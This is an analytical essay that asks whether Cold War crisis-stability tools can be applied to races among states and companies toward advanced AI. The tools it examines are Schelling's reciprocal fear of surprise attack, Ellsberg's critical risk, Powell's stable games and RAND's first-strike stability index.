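# Can Cold War measures of crisis stability be applied to races toward advanced AI?

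## What crisis stability means and what an AI version would have to measure

In nuclear strategy, crisis stability means that neither of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis has a reason to attack first out of fear of being attacked. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, when they realised that weapons built to deter a war could give both sides a reason to start one if those weapons were easy to destroy on the ground. Later analysts tried to quantify the temptation to strike first.

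Companies in the United States and elsewhere are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. If whoever builds it first gains a great deal, the fear of coming second might push companies and governments to act sooner than they otherwise would. Whether Cold War measures of crisis stability fit this race depends on what they measured and on what "going first" means when it doesn't require launching a missile.

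### A narrow kind of stability

Officials often speak of "strategic stability", a looser term than crisis stability. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) lists three uses of the term, taken from the American arms control official Edward Warner. In the narrowest sense, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. In a broader sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other. In the broadest sense, it means that they live in peace and harmony.

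Acton wants a narrower definition of crisis stability than any of these, one that counts only the incentive to use nuclear weapons first *because the other side seems about to*. If a weak state fires a nuclear weapon to stop a conventional invasion, the cause by this definition is not crisis instability, and the remedies are different. Hardened missile silos and better warning systems reduce the fear of a first strike, but they do little for a government that is losing a conventional war.

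Arms-race stability concerns the same fear over a longer period. It holds when fear that the opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis gives neither side an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force. Acton orders a frightened state's possible reactions by how long they take. The state can launch its weapons within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous year's crisis over Berlin, and this was part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba.

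Critics have objected that states go to war over politics, and that the characteristics of their missiles are rarely the deciding factor. Acton agrees, but replies that the concept was never meant to explain war in general, only one path by which a crisis that began for other reasons could turn nuclear. The formal models cover only part of that path. Several of them, including the first-strike stability index built at RAND, an American research organisation, use the technical properties of each side's forces to compare the results of attacking and waiting. These models leave out panic, bad advice and misread signals because nobody knows how to quantify them, so a good score is necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability.

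### Why vulnerable weapons tempt both sides

Under nuclear deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because it expects nuclear retaliation. That expectation is reasonable only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive the attack to retaliate. A state with enough survivable weapons to do this has secure retaliation.

In the early 1950s, the United States planned to send its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis, where they would stand close together within reach of Soviet aircraft. In a historical chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Michael Gerson describes how the RAND researcher Albert Wohlstetter calculated that 120 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy at least three quarters of the B-47 bombers sent to those bases, and perhaps as many as 85 percent.

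An example shows why this is dangerous for everyone. Suppose two states have 100 bombers each, and a first strike by either would destroy 80 of the other's. The state that strikes first faces retaliation from 20 bombers. If it waits and the other side strikes, it faces an attack by all 100. Now suppose both sides hide their 100 weapons in submarines, and a first strike would find only 5 of them. Striking first then reduces the attack a state faces from 100 weapons to 95, which gives it little reason to start a war.

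In the first situation, each side also has to consider what the other is thinking. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a main incentive for a surprise attack was "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Even if neither government wants a war, one may attack because it suspects the other has also seen the advantage of going first. Submarines offered a way to reduce this danger, and the US Navy argued for them partly because leaders with weapons that could survive an attack would "gain time to think in periods of tension".

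By this reasoning, the United States was safer if Soviet weapons were secure too, which many people found odd. Schelling recalls that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were developing invulnerable forces.

Gerson points out that American analysts had very little evidence about how Soviet leaders thought and mostly assumed that Moscow would reason as Washington did. That assumption may have been right. According to Acton, Soviet war planning in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an American attack could land, partly because Moscow was convinced that the Americans planned to do the same. But any measure of crisis stability needs an estimate of the rival's incentives, and a poor estimate will produce a number that is precise but misleading.

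### Preemption and prevention

People often confuse two defensive reasons to attack first. In *Striking First* (2006), Mueller, Castillo and colleagues define preemption as attacking because the enemy is about to attack, and prevention as attacking because it is better to fight now than later, usually because the enemy is growing stronger. A preventive attacker need not believe an enemy attack is imminent.

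American war plans of the 1950s are a nuclear example of preemption. President Eisenhower never had to give the order, but he intended to launch the bomber force on warning of a Soviet attack, before Soviet bombs could reach it. He observed that bombers in the air could be called back, while if the force "stayed on the ground it might never get off".

In the early 1960s President Kennedy and his advisers considered destroying China's nuclear programme through bombing or covert paramilitary operations, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2001) publicised. This would have been prevention, because China did not yet have a bomb and no nuclear attack was imminent. By the time of China's first test, in October 1964, President Johnson had decided against a confrontation. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* gives two reasons: his administration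 had concluded that the United States could live with a nuclear China, and a clash just before a presidential election looked politically unwise.

According to *Striking First*, two quantities matter in both kinds of decision. One is how certain the enemy is to attack if one does nothing. The other is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first. The decision is hard when the advantage is large but the threat is doubtful, or when the threat is nearly certain but the advantage is small.

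### Two games

Game theorists describe such decisions with a payoff table. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the cell where the row and column meet shows what each player receives. An equilibrium is a cell where neither player would gain by changing only its own choice.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple race to build nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1. A state that builds while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. If both build, each loses 1 and neither can take anything. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

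| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. A gets 1 instead of 0 if B refrains, and −1 instead of −2 if B builds. The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to build and lose 1 each, although both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with building as defection. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950 and had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

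A coordination game has a different structure. The numbers below come from an example in the *Game Theory* entry of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which hunters can catch a stag only together. Here the players choose between waiting and striking.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A strikes** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to wait, A prefers to wait (a payoff of 2 instead of 1). If A expects B to strike, A prefers to strike (1 instead of 0). There are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both strike, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

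The fear of surprise attack that Schelling described belongs in this second table. Suppose A thinks that B will strike with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 2(1 − *p*) to A on average, and striking is worth 1, so A should strike once *p* exceeds 0.5. That threshold is the critical risk. A player prefers to act first if it thinks the probability of its rival acting first is above the critical risk. A higher threshold means more stability, because A can tolerate more suspicion before it strikes. If A protects its forces so that being struck while waiting leaves it with 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 0.67.

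The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. In the first table, building beats refraining by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so A would build even if it were certain that B would not, and reassurance would not change its choice. Reassurance can work in a coordination game, which is why Eisenhower could sensibly propose in 1955 that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviets refused and called it a trick. Anyone computing a critical risk for an AI race therefore first needs to know which of the two games the race resembles.

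### What "going first" could mean in an AI race

To find that out, one has to know who acts, what that actor gains by acting first, what it loses by acting second, and whether both sides can hold back. For a nuclear crisis the answers are fairly clear. The actors are two governments. Striking first weakens the other side's retaliation, being struck first destroys much of one's own force, and both governments can hold back, as they did throughout the Cold War. For AI the answers depend on the act in question, and the existing literature covers at least four. Two of them involve no attack, and for those the relevant measure is the first-mover advantage, meaning how much better it is to develop or deploy advanced AI first than second.

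One is releasing a system early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models countries deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy has some chance, possibly a slim one, of controlling it and gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The second has no chance of controlling it, and a catastrophe would hurt both alike. Both could wait, but in the model's equilibrium they deploy sooner than would be best for them jointly.

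The same game can apply to companies, though their timing is harder to observe because the move that matters may come well before a release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal systems are ahead of what they have released. Rivals see the new capabilities only after a lag, and the longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build by secretly breaking an agreement to go slowly.

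Decisions about whether to speed up or pause AI development play out over months and years, which puts them nearer to arms-race instability on Acton's scale than to a decision made in a crisis. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that spends less effort on reducing risks. Acceleration improves a country's odds of reaching AGI first but doesn't guarantee it. The country that comes second still benefits from adopting the technology, so losing the race is unlike losing one's bombers in a first strike. Exactly one country develops AGI first whatever they choose, so mutual restraint in this model means racing more carefully. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, states choose between racing and pausing, so mutual restraint amounts to a moratorium.

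A state could also sabotage its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which states would sabotage the AI project of any country that sought sole dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sabotage delays the victim, which gives the saboteur more time. In the simplest model in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

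Finally, a state could go to war over AI. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. An attacker might target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, using anything from cyberattacks to long-range missiles. It would hope to stop a rival from becoming far more powerful, or to protect a lead it already has. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), think such a war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to keep a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to stop one. If they are right, the likelier attacker is the leader, which has little reason to fear that the laggard is about to strike. Its attack would be preventive rather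 than preemptive, so it is not obvious what probability a critical risk would refer to.

How much a country loses by coming second depends on what its leaders expect AGI to do. Mueller's definition of AGI includes the ability to improve itself without human help, and a leader who expects that may think a short delay would be fatal. But Mueller notes that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, believing that it would put the technology to better use. A government with that view would lose little by acting second, so it would have little temptation to act first.

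Policy can also change how much a state loses by coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) borrows from the measures that made the nuclear rivalry safer. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race. This is about as close as the AI literature comes to secure retaliation. In a coordination game, these measures would have the same effect as hiding the bombers. A state that waited while its rival went ahead would lose less, so its critical risk would rise.

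## Fear of being attacked first: the models of Schelling, Ellsberg and Powell

A critical risk is only useful alongside an estimate of how likely the rival is to strike. That likelihood is hard to estimate because it depends partly on how likely the rival thinks the other side is to strike. Schelling (1958) tried to work out where these mutual expectations lead in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper that later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960).

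Schelling's example is a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who has one too. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be glad to let him. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to fire first. Schelling points out that business partners are in the same position if each could run off with the joint assets and each suspects the other of planning to.

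### Whether small fears grow

Schelling asked whether fears like these could build on each other between two rational players who understood their situation. It seems natural that they would. A temptation too small to cause an attack by itself might grow with every round of "he thinks we think he'll attack" until somebody fired.

One could try to list each suspicion in turn: the probability that the rival wants to attack, the probability that he thinks I want to, the probability that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. Schelling gave up on this approach because the player would have to guess each probability separately, with no way to derive it from the ones before, and the list would end when he ran out of time or patience. Schelling needed a model that derived all the further suspicions from one or two known quantities.

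He started with this payoff table, in which R's payoff comes first:

| | C waits | C attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **R waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **R attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is another coordination game, since even a successful surprise attack (0.5) is worth less than peace (1). Schelling then added a single source of doubt, which is a fixed probability, known to both players, that a player who has decided to wait will attack anyway. The attack might result from irrationality, an accident, or a secret preference for war.

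Suppose this probability is 0.2 on each side. If both decide to wait, there is a 0.64 chance that nothing happens. One-sided attacks are equally likely in each direction and their effects cancel out, so waiting is worth 0.64 to each player. Attacking is worth only 0.4, because it catches the other side unprepared with probability 0.8 and is then worth 0.5. Both therefore still wait, although the danger has made waiting less valuable.

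If the probability is 0.8 on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1. Both players now attack, whatever they expect the other to decide, so the coordination game has become a prisoner's dilemma in which both end up with 0.

The two sides' probabilities can also differ. Let C be the dangerous side, with a probability of 0.8, and R the steady side, with 0.2. R attacks, because waiting is worth −0.14 to it and attacking is worth 0.1. C would do better to wait if R were going to wait (0.46 against 0.4). But C can work out that R will attack, so it attacks as well.

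A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, which is 0.5 in the table, and suffering one is worth −*h*. Schelling shows that a player should wait as long as the rival's fixed probability of attacking is below 1 − *h*. If both players' probabilities are below that limit, neither gives the other a reason to attack. Both know this, so neither needs to fear an attack made in self-defence. If even one player's probability is above the limit, both attack. In this model, mutual fear therefore either leaves a 10 percent danger unchanged or makes an attack certain, and never raises the danger to an intermediate level such as 30 percent.

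Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn. The player with the last move prefers peace and will attack only if something goes wrong. The player who moves just before knows this and so prefers peace too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. But the chance of something going wrong grows with the number of turns. If the rival has a 0.1 chance of attacking by mistake on each turn, the chance over six turns is 0.47, which is under the limit of 0.5. Over seven turns it is 0.52, so a player who faces seven such turns attacks at once.

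A state can therefore gain by making itself *less* able to launch a surprise attack. Suppose C's probability is 0.6 and R's is 0.2. R then prefers to attack (0.2 against 0.12), C anticipates this, and both get 0. If R's forces were instead too slow or too visible to surprise C, attacking would gain R nothing. R would wait, C would no longer have to forestall an attack, and R could expect 0.08. Schelling suggests that in such cases a state should be willing to pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

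### Nervousness and false alarms

Each side's fear does increase the other's when danger makes people more likely to attack without their deciding to. The burglar sees that the householder is frightened and his own hand starts to shake, which frightens the householder more.

The outcome depends on how strongly each man reacts to the other's chance of shooting. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of shooting even when calm, and adds half of what he believes the other's chance to be. Each man's probability rises from 5 percent to 7.5, then to 8.75, and settles at 10. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance, the probabilities settle at 50 percent. If each adds more than all of it, they climb until somebody is certain to shoot. Schelling's general condition for stability is that the two men's fractions, multiplied together, come to less than 1, so one jumpy player can be tolerable if the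 other is calm enough.

Schelling gives two ways in which a government of rational people could behave like this. In one, a council votes on whether to attack. If its members have different thresholds for supporting an attack, and attendance depends partly on chance, then a growing danger makes a majority for war more likely.

The other model is of a warning system, which can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. With a given amount of equipment, a government can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival sees the increased danger and does the same. Each may be making its best choice given what the other is doing, yet both would be safer if they both demanded more evidence.

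Suppose each of two identical sides has a 5 percent chance of attacking for reasons unconnected with warning, and a sensitive warning system adds a 10 percent chance of attacking on a false alarm. By Schelling's formula, the situation is then worth about 0.73 to each side, on a scale where certain peace is worth 1. Without warning systems, it would be worth 0.90. But an agreement to scrap them would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity depends largely on how long the people in charge are prepared to wait before they act, which inspectors cannot see. Scrapping them would also be dangerous if a successful surprise attack were worth more than peace, because the chance of detection would then help deter each side from attacking.

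### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND economist, looked at the same problem from one decision maker's position at a time. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), he set out the consequences for the Soviet Union of no all-out war, of striking first, and of being struck first. From these he worked out what he called the Soviet critical risk.

Let C_P be a player's cost under peace, C_F its cost if it strikes first, and C_S its cost if it is struck first. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will strike.

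- Waiting costs (1 − *p*) × C_P + *p* × C_S on average.
- Striking costs C_F, whatever the rival intended.
- Striking is therefore cheaper when *p* > (C_F − C_P) / (C_S − C_P).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk. Its numerator is how much worse it is to attack a rival that would have stayed peaceful than to be at peace, and its denominator is how much worse it is to be struck than to be at peace. The costs have to reflect the decision maker's attitude to risk, so that a certain loss of 50 is as bad as an even chance of losing 0 or 100. They can be in any unit, because doubling all three costs, or adding 10 to each, leaves the critical risk unchanged. This makes it possible to compare a missile crisis with a race between companies. The first-strike stability index that Kent and Thaler later built at RAND also starts from the costs of striking first and second, but turns them into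 ratios.

Suppose a state loses nothing in peace, 60 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. The critical risk is 60/100, or 0.6. Each of the other rows changes one of these losses.

| Situation | C_P | C_F | C_S | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| The rival moves its weapons to submarines | 0 | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| The state protects its own forces and cities | 0 | 60 | 75 | 0.80 |
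| The state leaves its forces more exposed | 0 | 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| The state is losing a limited war | 20 | 60 | 100 | 0.50 |

Submarines make the largest improvement here because they nearly remove the difference between a state's losses if it strikes first and its losses if it is struck first. If the two losses were equal, the critical risk would be 1, and a state would gain nothing by striking even if it were certain of being attacked. Ellsberg thought this should be the main aim. He recommended that the United States protect its retaliatory forces with measures that added little to its ability to strike first, such as Polaris submarines and mobile missiles.

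The last row shows that the critical risk measures more than the fear of attack. Neither side's weapons have changed, but peace has become less attractive and the threshold has dropped. If peace becomes worse for a state than striking first, the formula gives a negative number, and the state attacks even if it is sure that its rival won't. A state that expects a growing rival to exploit it later could be in this position. Such a commitment problem would enter the calculation through C_P. Acton would not count such an attack as crisis instability.

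Ellsberg also used a second index, the gap between the expected losses from striking and from waiting, given the state's current estimate of the chance of attack. In the starting example, if the state puts that chance at 0.2, the expected loss is 20 from waiting and 60 from striking, a gap of 40. With losses of 0, 6 and 10, the critical risk would still be 0.6, but the gap would be only 4. Ellsberg thought that a government with a larger gap would take more care to prevent accidents and unauthorised launches, and could absorb a larger shock before deciding to strike.

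His main example was a proposal to put American missiles in Europe. The missiles would stand at fixed, unprotected sites and take a long time to launch. Advocates reasoned that more missiles meant more retaliation and so a stronger deterrent. Ellsberg replied that a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy most of them on the ground, so they would barely raise the Soviet cost of striking first. But if the United States struck first, they would do great damage. If, for illustration, the Soviet C_F rises from 60 to 62 while C_S rises from 100 to 155, the Soviet critical risk falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

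The missiles would also lower the United States' own critical risk, because it could do more damage by striking first. Soviet planners, knowing this, would have more reason to expect an attack. So the missiles would both raise Moscow's suspicion and lower the level of suspicion at which it would strike. Ellsberg refers to Schelling for what happens next, and adds that the two countries' fears of each other matter most when both critical risks are low.

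One simplification in the formula can make a real difference. It gives a striker the same cost whether or not the rival was about to attack, although a rival on the point of launching may be much harder to catch unprepared. Schelling's payoff table allows for this, since an attacker gets 0.5 against a waiting rival but 0 against an attacking one. The threshold in that table is 0.5. If the attacker got 0.5 in both cases, as the simpler formula assumes, the threshold would be 0.33. Writing C_B for the cost when both strike, the general formula is:

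critical risk = (C_F − C_P) / [(C_F − C_P) + (C_S − C_B)]

When C_B equals C_F, this reduces to the simpler version. In the starting example, raising C_B from 60 to 80 would raise the critical risk from 0.6 to 0.75, because a preemptive strike would do less good when the other side is going to attack.

Ellsberg called his scheme "a machine for asking useful questions" and denied that it could provide answers. Even if the United States estimated that the Soviet Union was deterred, the estimate could be wrong, the potential losses could change during the crisis, or a subordinate could act without permission. Ellsberg also avoided presenting the two sides' decisions as a single game. The critical risk describes one player's preferences, and predicting whether an attack would happen also requires knowing what each player can reasonably believe about the other.

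### Powell's stable games

By the 1980s neither superpower could hope to escape terrible retaliation, even after a successful first strike. The usual view was that crises were still dangerous, because a preemptive attack might seem the least bad option if war seemed likely enough and striking first was even slightly better than striking second. Ellsberg's formula supports this view. If a state would lose 0 when neither side attacked, 90 when it struck first and 100 when it was struck first, it would still strike if it put the chance of an attack above 0.9.

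Two governments that understood each other's incentives might never reach that level of suspicion. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989), the political scientist Robert Powell identified four general conditions that together guarantee that nobody ever strikes, even though striking first has an advantage. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009), a chapter of a 1990 book that the publisher later put online, defines a large class of games in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is exactly zero, despite significant first-strike advantages.

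Powell concluded that the traditional logic of crisis stability overemphasizes first-strike advantages, which are one of several interacting factors. His conditions are sufficient for stability, but he does not claim that they are necessary, so a crisis that violates one might still end peacefully. They are useful mainly for tracing the source of danger, because if an attack occurs between rational states, at least one of the conditions must have failed.

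Powell assumes that there are only two nuclear superpowers, but he also shows that with M superpowers a crisis is still completely stable if the threshold for launching a first strike is above (M − 1)/M. That fraction is 0.5 for two powers, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. A state with a threshold of 0.6 would therefore meet this condition with one rival but not with two.

A counting argument simpler than Powell's games leads to the same fractions. Suppose three powers agree on how likely each of them is to strike first. Only one can be first, so the three probabilities add up to at most 1. Each power's danger is the chance that one of the other two strikes first. Each probability therefore counts toward two powers' dangers, and the three dangers add up to at most 2. At least one power must then put its danger at 0.67 or less, and it waits if its critical risk is higher than that. The remaining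 two now have only each other to fear, so at least one must put its danger at 0.5 or less. If its critical risk is higher than that, it waits too, and the third has no one to fear.

This matters for AI because several companies and more than one government are in the race. With each additional contestant, everyone needs a higher critical risk before this kind of reasoning can rule out a preemptive move. Schelling also mentions, crediting Arthur Lee Burns, that a third party could provoke a war between two others by launching an attack whose source they couldn't identify.

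The option of backing down can also keep a first-strike advantage from leading to war. Ellsberg's "wait" can stand for the best alternative to striking, which in a crisis may be to give the rival what it wants. Suppose again that the costs are 0, 60 and 100, and that a concession would cost 30 and end the danger. The state waits if it puts the chance of an attack below 0.3 and concedes if it puts the chance higher. It never strikes, so the critical risk of 0.6 doesn't affect its choice. If the rival might attack even after the concession, conceding is still better than striking as long as the chance of such an attack is below about 0.43. A government that expects its concessions to achieve nothing must again choose between striking and waiting.

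### Private information, accidents and frightened leaders

The counting argument fails if the players disagree about the odds. Suppose two governments each have a critical risk of 0.6, and each believes there is a 70 percent chance that the other will strike first. Both would attack, even though their beliefs can't both be right.

Governments may also encourage this kind of uncertainty on purpose. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled rational states that have incomplete information and an incentive to strike first. In his models, a counterforce strategy, which targets the enemy's weapons, convinces the adversary that the state might attack as a last resort, even though the strategy doesn't allow it to attack with confidence. The state can use the adversary's fear in bargaining. If Wagner is right, a government may be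 reluctant to offer the reassurance that would make a crisis safer.

Other modellers found that small changes in the set-up can reverse the result. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two extended versions of an existing model of escalation. Their solutions switched from restraint to preemption depending on the game's structure and the values they gave to the outcomes. Powell's theorem is therefore best read as applying to a particular class of crises, to which a real crisis may not belong.

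In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) examine when aggression leads to more aggression between risk-averse players bargaining over a contested resource. If conflict does the players little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, a player that expects aggression becomes more inclined to be aggressive itself. Otherwise, it becomes more inclined to hold back. Taken at face value, this means Schelling's spiral fits all-out nuclear war poorly, because such a war would be so destructive. The spiral better fits a hostile act that does little harm, such as a cyberattack on a rival's AI project.

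Accidents are harder to fit into these models. Schelling's model includes them as a fixed probability, which somebody has to estimate. He complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) that novelists had been more explicit in public than analysts about how an accidental war might start. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats the problem as a separate dimension, classifying crises by the strength of the incentives to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. On this view, two crises with the same critical risk could unfold very differently if leaders were losing control of events in one of them.

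It is also unclear how much stability a government should want. During the Cold War, American strategists wanted Soviet leaders to believe that a conventional war in Europe might turn nuclear, which was believable only if nuclear forces were not perfectly stable. According to *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), they spoke of "coupling" the two levels of war because "destabilising" would have sounded bad. Scholars have similarly debated whether India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests helped cause their war in Kargil the following year.

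The most basic criticism is that frightened people don't calculate like this. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) wrote short stories that ended in a plausible decision to launch a first strike, compared them with psychological research on bad decisions, and sorted the lines of reasoning that led to that decision. Most involved desperation and fatalism. The leaders in the stories came to believe that total war was inevitable, that the enemy was almost certain to strike if they didn't, or that going second would be far worse than going first.

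The formula can represent each of these beliefs, since a fatalistic leader has a high *p* and a panicky one an inflated C_S. Davis expected leaders in a crisis to give extra weight to the worst case, while peacetime analysts would use the expected case. Suppose an analyst puts the costs at 0, 90 and 100 and reports a reassuring critical risk of 0.9. A leader who thinks only of the worst possible result of waiting might put C_S at 200, which lowers the critical risk to 0.45. Davis wanted governments to remind their leaders constantly that a first strike could not save the country either, so that they would see little difference between going first and going second.

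## The first-strike stability index built at RAND

Davis's advice makes sense only if a first strike would do little to save the country that launched it. In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, tried to calculate how much of the country a first strike would save. In his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), Kent explains why he distrusted the usual test of deterrence, which compared how the Soviet Union would fare in a nuclear war with how it would fare at peace. War always came out far worse, because even a modest number of surviving American weapons could do enormous damage. But in a crisis, Soviet leaders might compare the harm they would suffer if they struck first with the harm they would suffer if they waited and were struck, and American leaders might be making the same comparison.

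Kent wanted to measure what he called first-strike stability. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines it as a condition in which each of two superpowers believes that a crisis would give the other no reason to attack first. This is narrower than crisis stability, because it depends only on each side's nuclear forces and how they are deployed. Kent reasoned that whatever else might start a war, governments could at least make sure their own weapons were not a prominent cause.

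### From weapons to a single number

The calculation begins with an imagined attack. The attacker fires some of its weapons at the enemy's nuclear forces to weaken the retaliation, and keeps the rest for what Kent called the enemy's value, meaning its population, war industries, leaders and forces for fighting abroad. Among the nuclear forces, it attacks the most rewarding targets first: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos. It may not attack areas of ocean where submarines might be hiding, because that uses many weapons for little return. The calculation shows how many weapons the attacker has left for the enemy's value and how many the enemy has left for retaliation.

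The next step converts those weapons into damage, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. Each additional weapon does less damage than the one before, because the attacker hits the most valuable targets first. RAND estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

In RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, published in 1989, Kent and David Thaler turned damage into a cost for each side:

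cost = own damage + *w* × (1 − enemy damage)

The second term is the damage a state wanted to inflict but didn't. The weight *w* sets how much the state cares about this compared with its own losses. Kent used 0.3, though the method works with any value. If each side loses 70 percent of its value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. With a weight of 0.3, a state would be willing to lose another 3 percent of its own value to destroy another 10 percent of the enemy's.

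Each side has a cost if it strikes first (C_F) and a cost if it is struck first (C_S). The index is the product of two ratios:

index = (C_F / C_S for one side) × (C_F / C_S for the other)

If striking first would not reduce either side's costs, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If either side could strike first at no cost, the index is 0. Kent treated 0 and 1 as the limits. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory used a similar ratio and found that his can exceed 1 if the attacker's warheads are poor enough. In the example in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), this happens when a warhead has less than about a 40 percent chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. An attacker would then waste so many weapons that it would be better off being struck first.

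The table below applies the formula to two pairs of identical states, one with survivable forces and one with vulnerable forces. The damage figures are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

| Forces | Who strikes first | Own damage | Enemy damage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable | This state | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Survivable | The enemy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Vulnerable | This state | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.315 |
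| Vulnerable | The enemy | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.16 |

With survivable forces, each side's ratio is 0.83/0.96, or 0.86, and the index is about 0.75. With vulnerable forces, each ratio is 0.27 and the index is about 0.07. In the second case, a state keeps most of its cities and industry if it strikes first and may lose nearly everything if it waits.

Kent normally used the index to compare one set of forces with another, and he did not claim that it measured the absolute level of stability. The calculation includes no estimate of how often crises occur or how suspicious the two governments are, so an index of 0.75 does not mean a 25 percent chance of war.

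Multiplying the ratios also hides which side is tempted to attack. The index is 0.1 if one side's ratio is 0.1 and the other's is 1, but it is also 0.1 if both ratios are about 0.32. Schelling's argument partly justifies using a single number, since one side's temptation to attack endangers both. But a government that wants to improve the situation needs the separate ratios to see whose weapons are too exposed.

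### Cuts, alerts and hidden missiles

Kent's group concluded that the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s were fairly stable. Even on an ordinary day, each side had enough survivable weapons that the other could not greatly reduce its own losses by striking first.

Kent and colleagues were less encouraging about arms control. They found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the totals. Suppose a navy keeps 20 of its 30 missile submarines at sea. If a treaty halves the fleet and the navy still keeps two thirds of it at sea, only 10 submarines are safe from attack instead of 20. A ban on mobile land-based missiles would also have reduced stability, because those missiles are hard for an attacker to find. Kent and colleagues therefore wanted governments to combine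 cuts with better basing.

By the same logic, larger arsenals are not necessarily dangerous. As long as both sides keep a large retaliatory force that the other can't target, the index changes little if each adds weapons that could attack silos. Kent acknowledged that an arms race would harm relations between the superpowers in other ways. His group also concluded, but decided not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on a treaty could improve stability. If each side knew that the other had hidden extra missiles but didn't know where, neither could destroy them in a first strike.

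Canavan's results on cuts look more encouraging. He compared missiles carrying three warheads with missiles carrying one. Three-warhead missiles are attractive targets because an attacker can destroy three warheads with one of its own. In his example, when each side has 1,000 missiles, the ratio of the cost of striking first to the cost of striking second is about 0.6 for three-warhead missiles and about 1 for single-warhead missiles. When he reduced each side to 100 missiles, the ratio for three-warhead missiles rose to within about 10 percent of the ratio for single-warhead ones.

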